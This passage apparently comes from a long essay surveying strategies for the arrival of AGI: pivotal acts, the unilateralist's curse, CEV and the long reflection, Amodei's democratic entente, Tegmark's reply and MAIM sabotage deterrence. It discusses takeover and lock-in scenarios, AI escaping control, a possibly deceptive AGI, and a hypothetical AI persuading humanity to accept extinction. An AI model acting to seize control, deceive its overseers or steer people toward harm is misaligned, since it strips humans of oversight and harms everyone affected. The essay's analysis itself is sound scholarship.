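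One critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5%, and said that the proposals people dismissed on their forum were the gradual ones. Bensinger gave about the same chance that pivotal processes would be what saves humanity, if anything does. He suggested that each side publicly treat the other's approach as worth evaluating. Critch had made his own case in public, where anyone could answer it.

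Critch and Bensinger are partly talking about different things, because people can debate pivotal acts in public and still oppose a company's plan to carry one out. The company would probably keep such a plan secret, for the same reason a government would keep a planned surprise nuclear attack secret.

Wentworth and Critch used the word "villain" differently, which has caused some of the trouble. Wentworth sometimes advised people to think of themselves as villains, because people trying to be good tend to copy fictional heroes, who never sacrifice one bystander to save ten. Critch borrowed the word to describe the kind of people a lab planning a pivotal act would attract, and he didn't mean it as a recommendation.

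The phrase "pivotal act" also drew complaints. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to people using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years. A commenter preferred to drop the term because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that may be harder to solve, and asked readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years. Bensinger answered that AGI has no precedent, so the rarity of such acts is little evidence of whether people will need one now. The post's author did not mind if people avoided the term, as long as they did not weaken its meaning. Critch had in effect already avoided it by keeping "pivotal" for the outcome and dropping "act".

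### Which objections depend on being wrong

One way to sort these objections is to imagine a project that cannot be wrong about the danger, its AI or its own motives. Other groups would still distrust it, because they could not know it was infallible, and rivals would still be afraid and might still race. These objections concern strategy, as does Wentworth's reply that the unilateral route is more likely to work. The worries that the team would act rashly or that its AGI was deceiving it would disappear. The project would still need outsiders' help, but it would no longer need them to find its mistakes.

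The writer Scott Alexander proposed a norm that tests this second group of objections. He suggested that good people who happen to be able to stop every rival should take the opportunity. He agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he argued that a project with this ability would know that AGI has arrived, that others are probably close behind, and that regulation has failed to prevent it. He doubted that the norm would encourage racing, because ruthless people ignore norms anyway and good people should be equally content for another good person to get there first.

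A reader doubted that an AI's ability to disable its competitors would prove that something far more powerful was about to appear, since it might only need to find a few bugs in widely used software. The word "good" is a greater problem, because almost every team will consider itself good, and most people would have said the same of Marcus Aurelius.

Alexander saw the danger of a team acting before it was sure its AI was aligned. He thought teams should weigh the costs and benefits as they would for any other decision, and asked whether there was any reason to expect them to be systematically biased in doing so. There is such a reason, and it applies even if no individual team is biased.

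### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges, with some error, whether it would do good. If they all act on their own judgment, the action happens even if only one of them favors it. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic person, who is likely to be the one who most overestimates the action's value.

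Suppose ten groups could each stop all rival AI projects, and that doing so would be harmful. If each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one group acts is therefore about 40%.

The curse also affects what a group should conclude from its own opinion. Suppose the act is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a group favours a good act 30% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. A group that favours the act can put the chance that it is good at 86%. If the group then learns that nine others considered the same question independently and decided against, the chance falls to 28%. Alexander's norm leaves out this evidence, which gives a team reason to doubt its own judgment however careful its analysis was.

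Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this situation share their evidence and reasoning where they can. If they can't, each should become more reluctant to act alone, or defer to what the group would decide, for instance by a vote.

The curse is weaker if the groups' errors are correlated, as they may be if all ten have read the same essays and use the same methods. With perfectly correlated errors, the chance that any of them acts wrongly is only 5%, the same as for one group. If the errors are perfectly correlated half the time and independent the other half, the chance is about 23%.

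Correlated errors also make requiring agreement less effective. If errors were independent, requiring six of the ten groups to agree would cut the chance of a wrong act from 40% to about three in a million. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote. Laboratories in the same field, whose staff often move from one to another, are probably somewhere in between, so a project that consults only its peers learns less than it would from the same number of independent groups. The neutral outsiders in Critch's proposal are more likely to make different mistakes, although they will know less about AI.

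The unilateralist's curse does not apply in the same way if only one project can ever act, because the decision then doesn't fall to the most optimistic of several projects. But Yudkowsky's argument assumes that several projects will be able to build AGI within a short time of one another, and each additional project that could carry out a pivotal act adds another chance for someone to misjudge it.

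The same arithmetic is a reason not to let everyone block a decision. If ten governments each have a veto and an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good agreement, they will lose the agreement about 40% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore apply their principle to people who spoil an initiative as well as to people who start one. A process that needs most of the governments to agree, but lets none of them block it alone, makes it less likely that one government's mistake will start a bad initiative or stop a good one. The governments that agree must then decide what to do about one that refuses, which is the question Yudkowsky put to Critch.

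## Soares's plan to end the danger without choosing the future

A project that stopped every rival would hold more power than any government ever has. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, often heard people object to pivotal acts on the grounds that a few people should not have so much control over everyone's future. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he agrees, but argues that a project can end the danger without deciding what comes afterwards.

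### Two stages

Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. He supports more modest efforts at coordination, but he doesn't expect such a collaboration, so he thinks the job will fall to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. In his view, that group should first end the immediate danger that someone will destroy the world with AGI. It should then hand the larger questions about the future to some process that leaves room for moral growth. It should make no lasting decisions until the danger is over, and it should not hurry after that.

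Soares includes the second stage because he thinks it would be a tragedy if any present society fixed its own morality forever. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so two thousand years ago. His rule applies to the opinions of the group itself, of its company or country, and of humanity as a whole today, so a single world referendum that settled everything for good would break it.

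Soares argues only briefly against leaving the whole job to a committee, saying that committee-run institutions do not work very well. One commenter added that ending slavery, eradicating smallpox and landing on the Moon were not worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is a poor example, since the World Health Organization ran that campaign and both superpowers supported it during the Cold War. The complaint about committees is also a problem for his second stage, in which very many people would presumably have to deliberate together about much harder questions.

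Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance, questioned the first stage in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post. He thought it was too early to call worldwide collaboration infeasible, and risky to plan on a pivotal act. Rob Bensinger replied that most hopes for governance seemed to require about fifty years of living with human-level AGI, and that the world might get five years or one. Belfield answered that arms control had moved faster than that. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed it in 1972. The ideas behind nuclear deterrence dated from around 1960 and led to a treaty by 1972. These examples only partly support him, because twelve years is too long for Bensinger's timetable, and the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban, which had taken four years to agree.

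### Coherent extrapolated volition

Soares says little about the process that would take up the larger questions, because he finds that people hear any concrete proposal as coming from one more political faction. He expects that anyone who thinks hard about the process will reinvent ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long ago. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

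Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

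The same idea can apply to character. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve and tells himself he is protecting other people, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a less hateful person. If he became one, the plan would horrify him, so the murder is not part of his volition.

CEV would do this for everyone at once, roughly as follows:

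1. The AI models the minds of the people now alive.
2. It works out what they would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they want to be, and had matured together instead of alone.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved people agree. A strong and settled wish counts for more than a confused one, so a firm 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled 60%. Forbidding something takes less agreement than steering everyone towards something.
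4. It asks what they would want in place of this procedure, and rewrites or replaces itself accordingly.

Because of the last step, Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a way of asking people what solution they want. The AI should shut down if people would not want it to act on their extrapolated wishes at all, and it should stop rather than guess if those wishes prove too chaotic to predict. Yudkowsky was still changing the design as he wrote, and two days after drafting the rules for weighing agreement in step 3, he decided to include them only if they did not make the initial dynamic too hard to change. Nobody has built anything like CEV.

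The programmers would set its starting conditions, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They would have to define what it means to know more, decide how far to extrapolate, and choose whose minds count at the start. He would include all living people and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also considers whether someone should check the result before the AI acts on it. The programmers might do this themselves, or they might appoint a tolerant outsider, whom he calls a Last Judge, to answer only yes or no. But a good future would probably shock anyone from the present. Even most American abolitionists of 1800, he thinks, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge with a veto might therefore block moral progress, but without one nobody would catch a mistake. He leaves the question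 open.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described an alternative that doesn't require a machine to extrapolate what people would want. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security?*, he proposes a strategy in three phases, in which humanity reaches existential security, undertakes the Long Reflection, and then achieves its potential. Existential security means that humanity's long-term potential is safe. In a passage reproduced in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines that once humanity is secure, people would take their time to consider what they truly want and which possible future would be best.

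In the long reflection, people would do their own thinking and could answer back, whereas CEV relies on a model of each person. On Mill's account of how people correct their mistakes, this is a large advantage. But the long reflection is also a much vaguer proposal. *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection published the same day as Ord's book, asks how anyone would implement the idea and notes that there were very few public sources on it. Somebody would have to keep the peace, decide who takes part, settle what people may do before the reflection ends (whether they may claim other planets, for instance) and announce that it has ended. In Soares's plan, the group that stopped the rivals would do this at first. If existential security required permanent surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes, part of the future would be settled before the reflection began.

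Soares mentions the long reflection approvingly but sees no value in delay for its own sake. He says the reflection might take little calendar time if aligned AIs or fast-running copies of people did most of the thinking.

### What becomes of the infallibility charge

The two stages answer part of Mill's complaint that whoever silences others decides the question for them. A group that leaves others to decide what a good future looks like doesn't need to know the answer itself. It only has to believe that extinction would be terrible and that people should be able to improve their morality, and few would dispute either belief.

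The group still has to be right about three other things. Its rivals must be as dangerous as it thinks, a judgment that every pivotal act depends on. Its members must give up power when the time comes. The process that takes over must work as they intend, although nobody has tried one before and a bad one may be impossible to withdraw.

With a 20% chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe and an even chance that it works, the formula from the discussion of Mill gave a threshold of 33% for the danger from rivals. If there is also a 30% chance that a successful group will never give up power, and that outcome is counted as being as bad as extinction, the threshold rises to 53%. If permanent rule by the group is only half as bad as extinction, the threshold is 43%. The figures are invented, but a modest doubt about the group's restraint makes a large difference to the threshold.

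### Whether the able are also the trustworthy

Soares thinks this doubt should be small. He argues that a group that solves alignment well enough to end the danger has shown great competence and unusual sanity, and that such people are more likely to be willing to give up power. He also argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and that capable people should see this. He adds that every serious alignment researcher he knows of is trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future, which a cynic would not have predicted.

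The last point is evidence, but only about people who have no such power and whose colleagues admire them for saying they don't want it. We can only predict how they would behave under the pressure of having the world's only AGI, several hostile governments and a divided staff. The researchers also may not be the ones who decide. A critic in the comments expected that somebody would try to steal or seize the technology during its development, and that the ideal team of moral scientists would probably not make the final decisions.

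The same critic said that most, perhaps all, groups that have seized power while promising to look after the people they ruled have abused it horribly. "All" is too strong, because George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. But he gave them up to a Congress and a republic that already existed, and the citizens had guns. A group with a decisive advantage in AI would have no comparable body to answer to.

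Even if Soares is right that ability and restraint go together, a group that succeeds may still be more likely to keep power than to hand it over. Suppose that one in five of the groups trying to build AGI would really hand over power, and that these groups are three times as likely as the others to solve alignment. The chance that a group that solves alignment would hand over power is then 43%, much better than 20% but still less than half.

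*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the AI research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to expect the opposite correlation. Dictators are people who sought power, and they are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic or sadistic. A global dictator could also avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. Soares could reply that his group would gain power by solving a scientific problem, which selects for different traits. That is plausible, but raising the money and winning the race probably select for ambition too.

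MacAskill also says that decent people would be tempted to keep power, because having it later helps protect whatever they value. A group that believes in liberal democracy may think it reckless to give up power if fascists might take over in a century. Moral humility protects against selfishness better than against this fear, because the group can sincerely believe it is keeping power for everyone else's sake.

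### The objection that no procedure is neutral

Several readers criticized the Roman example. One pointed out that fixing Roman values forever would be no tragedy to a Roman. Someone answered that Roman values would not have survived reflection, and that a Roman who locked them in would be like a five-year-old choosing a career for life. The first reader was not convinced, arguing that values change for many reasons, including conquest, and that the beliefs of a conquered people's descendants are no evidence of what their ancestors would have concluded by thinking. The example shows that most people today are glad the Romans failed to fix the future. It is weaker evidence of a process that improves morality, since people in any age tend to approve of the changes that produced their own views.

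A commenter's main objection was that people cannot avoid locking in a morality by handing control to a neutral procedure, because no such procedure exists. There are many ways to work out what someone would want on reflection, and they give different answers. For example, an AI might model people's reactions to extreme and highly persuasive experiences, then conclude that they want changes they would now find appalling. People can choose between procedures only by using the values they already have, so the choice will reflect those values. The commenter did not think this was a disaster, but wanted Soares to admit it.

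In another exchange, the problem arises as soon as the AI lets its simulated people argue with one another, because some will threaten or bully others into giving up their views. The programmers can forbid coercion, but they must first define it, and people disagree about what counts.

A defender replied that Soares was asking the people who control the AGI not to favour their own current values over everyone else's, or over the values people would hold if they understood morality better. He had never promised a future without human values. The defender guessed that high-stakes moral questions would require few or no arbitrary choices, because people's values converge on what matters. On reflection, people would largely agree about slavery. They would still disagree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but nobody needs a single answer to that, and the universe is big enough for people to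 live in different ways.

Most of the difficult cases lie between slavery and ice cream. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that present agreement is a poor guide to them. People with very different ideals all want health and wealth now, because these are useful for almost anything. With far more advanced technology, they could pursue the ideals themselves, which diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who decided that only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

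This argument concerns agreement on a future that is nearly the best possible, but many people would settle for a very good one. Yudkowsky himself accepted that different starting points might lead to different results, and did not mind as long as each was a nice place to live. So the lack of a neutral procedure need not ruin the plan, but it does affect whom the group ought to consult. Finding the correct way to extrapolate human wishes would be a technical job for the programmers if there were only one, but if there are many, and the choice between them depends on values, other people have a claim to take part in choosing.

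Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade than in convergence. For example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to those who want the greatest total happiness, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. That supports the defender's point about a big universe, but a bargain needs parties with something to offer, and once a single group has disabled all its rivals, the others would have only what it chose to give them.

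### Whether a Catholic's values would survive

In the dispute over convergence, the defender considered whether a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks pleasure is the only good, would want incompatible futures even after ideal reflection. The defender did not expect this, arguing that Catholicism is not stable under reflection because it is false and a mind has to avoid certain simple true thoughts to go on believing it. The defender would also bet against hedonic utilitarianism but regarded it as a much more open question.

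This remark is harmless in an online discussion by Mill's standard, because any Catholic could reply. Many people share the opinion, and it may well be correct. It becomes dangerous if the people who design the process think this way. They would then have the kind of confidence Mill warned about, expecting the beliefs of more than a billion people to disappear during the calculation and assuming, without asking them, that those people would agree.

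CEV does have a safeguard. The programmers would not tell the AI that Catholicism is false, and if it is true, people who knew more would presumably find out. Yudkowsky imagines members of al-Qaeda who are writing a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He thinks they might accept a procedure much like his because they would expect people who knew more to see the truth of Islam, while he expects something quite different. A Catholic could accept CEV for the same reason. But at most one of these expectations can be correct, so some of these people would be consenting to a procedure they would have refused had they known the result.

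The safeguard also depends on how the designers treat surprises. Another commenter asked what readers would think if a thousand years of careful philosophy concluded that people should eat babies. Most would decide that the philosophy had gone wrong. Programmers who were sure that Catholicism was false would react similarly if their first test predicted a Catholic world. They would look for a bug, change the definition of "knowing more", and run the test again. A secular result would not alarm them, so their opinions could shape the outcome even if nobody intended to impose them.

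Yudkowsky warned about a version of this in 2004. He wrote that in everyday life, people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree with, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Yudkowsky thought different rules would apply to a superintelligence, which could extrapolate far more reliably. But the people who design and test it would be humans with the same weakness. The long reflection is better here because the Catholic would be present to object.

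### Carlsmith on human and artificial values

Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the future's values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the charge in a series of essays on otherness and control. One of them, *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024), examines Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so that a powerful AI whose goals are only slightly wrong would produce a worthless future. The standard example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

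Carlsmith asks why this argument would apply only to AIs. People differ from one another too, and some of his friends hold views that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value, such as being content with perfect experiences inside a simulation. If small differences ruin the future once somebody optimises hard enough, most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other. At the extreme, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self if a book had changed their mind.

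Carlsmith does not hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. But he says something must stop the argument from going that far, and the usual answer is that human values would converge on reflection. He calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis about the facts that nobody has yet defended.

This creates a problem for Soares's plan, which needs differences among people's values to matter little and an AI's differences from those values to be disastrous. If people's values agree well enough that it hardly matters who starts the process, a moderately misaligned AI might also produce a tolerable outcome, and the case for drastic action weakens. If even small differences are disastrous, it matters a great deal who starts the process. Soares can answer that all humans share a kind of brain and a long evolutionary history that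 no AI has, so human differences may fall within a safe range while AI differences do not. That could be true, but Carlsmith asks how much similarity would be enough, and nobody has measured it.

He suggests seeing alignment partly as a question about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, but they live together tolerably because laws, rivals and limited strength keep any of them from imposing their ideal world on the rest. He adds that a balance of power is not enough, since several AIs that all wanted worthless things would still produce a worthless future, and people who care about good things need some power to protect those things. A pivotal act would remove most of the existing balance at once and rely on the winners' values in its place.

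### After the rivals are gone

Soares says that much of the difficulty disappears if the group chooses not to rush once the danger is over. But stopping the rivals removes only one reason to hurry. The winning group and the people it answers to may still have others, a problem known as internal time pressure. Around 60 million people die every year, for instance, and a superintelligence might save many of them. Some members may also fear that a colleague will seize the AI, or that governments will take it from them.

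One thought experiment ends badly despite generous assumptions. The United Nations Security Council authorises an AI that permanently stops all unapproved projects and guarantees that any later superintelligence will do exactly what its designers specify. A world electorate must choose that specification quickly. All the candidates are excellent except one, which adds up everybody's preferences after adjusting them to a common scale and has a flaw nobody has noticed. If that one wins, the resulting AI makes people's lives very pleasant and gently persuades them to accept extinction, and humanity dies out after a few dozen generations. The designers appoint a Last Judge with the power to veto the outcome, but the judge turns out to be an anxious mind that cannot bring itself to veto a world full of happy people. More time would have exposed the flaw, but stopping every rival project did not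 provide enough.

Recent work on lock-in suggests that delay has dangers too. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty. Its leaders need no plan to rule forever, because they only have to prefer a little more security at each step. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent. The two stages of Soares's plan may not stay separate, because the surveillance and force a group needs to prevent new AI projects during a pause are also what it would need to stay in power afterwards.

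MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a hopeful version of the same process, where "viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach a nearly ideal future. The country that leads in AI might pause for one month, find that it needs longer, and extend the pause a little at a time. It might also invite every country to a one-month convention to write a one-year constitution, which would then be renegotiated. A month is much easier to agree to than several decades, and people would decide on each extension with better information. One reader objected that a series of ever longer constitutions is also a gradual lock-in. Whether it is presumably depends on whether countries other than the leader can refuse an extension. Renewal is a formality unless they can let a constitution lapse, in which case it is a chance to correct mistakes.

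The technology that makes lock-in possible might also help a group keep its promise. *Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how an AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its owners would give it the constitution as its goal, put it or AIs loyal to the same rules in charge of the police and army, and store copies in several places. They could also periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. The constitution need not be permanent. A group could instruct the AGI to transfer power to an elected assembly after five years, even if the group had changed its mind by then. Forethought's *better futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open.

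That would replace trust in the group's character with trust in a mechanism, which is an improvement if outsiders can inspect the mechanism. They would have to do so before the group acted, because afterwards they could no longer insist on changes. A project that planned its pivotal act in secret could not allow that inspection.

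## Coalitions and states that would hold back rivals' AI

A pivotal act requires an AI that nobody has built and a group willing to use it against the rest of the world, but governments can already restrict chip sales and sabotage data centres. Two proposals from people close to those in power rely on these abilities. One is for a coalition of democracies to try to win the race to powerful AI, and the other is for each great power to stop the others from winning it.

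### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by itself, since it will probably make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His plan has four parts:

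1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
2. It uses its lead to achieve "robust military superiority".
3. It shares the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
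4. The remaining adversaries, increasingly isolated, decide that they are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits.

Countries can refuse to join this plan, and it does not involve destroying anyone's chips. But those that refuse will face a military they cannot beat, which is part of the reason to accept. An adversary that gave in would be agreeing roughly as Stalin might have agreed to Russell's ultimatum, although Amodei offers much more in return and does not propose a first strike.

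Amodei says that "even just a temporary" lead might be enough, but he hopes the coalition can turn it into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", in which democracies remain dominant, as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed. Voters in the member states could still correct many of the coalition's mistakes by replacing their governments, but people outside it would have no vote, and their own rulers may not represent them either.

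The plan also depends on how other countries interpret it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, attacks Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and its successors for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself look aggressive to another. The critic also thinks Americans should ask whether a country is aggressive abroad rather than autocratic at home. That is a sensible test of whom to fear, but it leaves out the people who would live under automated repression, whom Amodei also wants to protect.

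### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. He argues that if the West does this, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

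His argument depends on the claim that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He says most alignment work on language models has trained them not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with other software, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He concludes that any company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control.

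That last inference is hasty because a method for controlling an AI might also help competitors build a better one. But the challenge is fair, since a coalition that asks everyone to trust it with a superintelligence should let critics examine its reasons for thinking it can control one.

One reader of Tegmark's essay thought Tegmark and Amodei disagreed mainly about which disaster is more likely. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. It also matters a great deal whether China would hold back if the West did.

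Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coalition would have a four-in-five chance of winning a race against China, that China would win if it raced alone, and that permanent autocracy would be half as bad as losing control of AI. If any race has a 25% chance of ending in loss of control, the coalition should hold back only if the chance that China would also hold back is at least 48%. If the chance of losing control is 80%, a 9% chance that China would hold back is enough. Tegmark therefore doesn't need to be very hopeful about China, and someone who thinks the technical risk is moderate can reasonably reach Amodei's conclusion.

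As an alternative, Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would forbid AGI until its makers could give quantitative safety guarantees, much as regulators require a nuclear reactor's meltdown risk to be below 0.0001% a year. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. But a country that builds AGI may hope to keep most of the gains while everyone shares the risk, so self-interest may be a weaker motive for regulating AGI.

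Tegmark writes that all of humanity should have a say in its destiny, but his plan ends with the United States and China "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting similar standards. This would also stop rivals by force or pressure, with two powers in charge instead of a coalition. It is easier to defend than the entente because both powers would be bound by the rule they imposed, and a developer who met the standard could go ahead. Other countries would still have little say in the standard.

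### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei kept the main idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement that would get them to stop too. But he also worried that democracies could abuse AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the essay's central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

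He described the coalition more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

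This version does more to limit the power of the coalition's own members. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models, and governments to be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He accepts that stricter rules may soon be necessary. These measures answer part of Tegmark's objection. However, an AI could escape control before anyone decides whether to release it, and developers outside the coalition would not have to submit their models for testing.

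Amodei no longer suggests that a temporary lead might be enough. The coalition would contain and outcompete repressive governments for as long as they stayed repressive, so its lead would have no fixed end date.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would probably provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They reason that if a state racing towards superintelligence loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it finishes.

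They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in this situation, because large data centres are hard to protect and spies can easily get into most AI companies.

A state that felt threatened by a rival's AI project would start by spying on it, and might then secretly degrade it. If that failed, the state could openly attack the project's computers and then physically strike its data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

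They also suggest ways to keep such a conflict small. States should tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and build large data centres far from cities. States should also leave those centres unfortified, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help a state avoid attacking a site that only runs chatbots. Controls on chips would keep terrorists and rogue states, which are harder to deter, from building dangerous AI of their own.

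Hendrycks and colleagues contrast MAIM with a pivotal act. Under MAIM, several states hold one another back with spies, hackers and missiles they already have, and none of them gets superintelligence. Nobody has to align a powerful AI first, which removes the most difficult of Yudkowsky's premises. No one gains the power to settle the future alone, so a successful standoff would be nearly the opposite of Bostrom's singleton.

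But each capable state could veto a rival's project by force. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse in which the most alarmed state decides for all. If five states each had an independent 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, there would be a 23% chance each year that at least one would do so.

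The state under attack does not consent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the bid for dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, while the threat of sabotage preserves a balance of power. This reply is strong by Mill's standard, because he defended the freedom to act at one's own risk, and the builder is risking other people's lives too. It justifies some interference, but it doesn't establish whether the attacker has judged the danger correctly. Countries without capable intelligence services would have no veto and would have to rely on the judgment of countries that have them.

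Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that as AI makes countries richer, relations will improve enough for them to supervise a slow "intelligence recursion" together and share the benefits. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research and development by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues would like the accepted risk to stay near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can currently show that a superintelligence would be anywhere near that safe. If the standoff continued until somebody could, it would work much like an indefinite moratorium, with sabotage in place of a treaty.

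### Detection, red lines and restraint

MAIM can only work if states notice a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so he published this criticism of his own plan.) False alarms are a problem even for good intelligence services. Suppose one of twenty large data centres is secretly running an intelligence recursion, and an agency has a 90% chance of flagging it and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. About half of the agency's flags would be false alarms.

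States must also agree on what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja give an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated, as a clear red line, and distinguish it from people using AI to help with research. That distinction has become harder to apply. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and a laboratory could go from mostly to fully automated research without any visible event that a rival could cite.

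David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that with better inspections states could set earlier red lines. They add that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test exactly how destructive it would have to be. But deliberate vagueness is much harder to use with AI, because states may be unable to see when a rival crosses the threshold, whereas everyone would notice a power grid going down.

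The standoff also requires leaders to stop at the least violent step that works, and the victim to accept the loss without retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

The attackers would have to restrain themselves too. A state that had just crippled its rivals' projects would have a clear lead and be strongly tempted to continue its own. MAIM stays mutual only if the great powers are roughly equally able to sabotage one another and to recover. If one of them is much better at both, sabotage could give it the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

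### RAND's criticism and the reply

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the proposal's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged.

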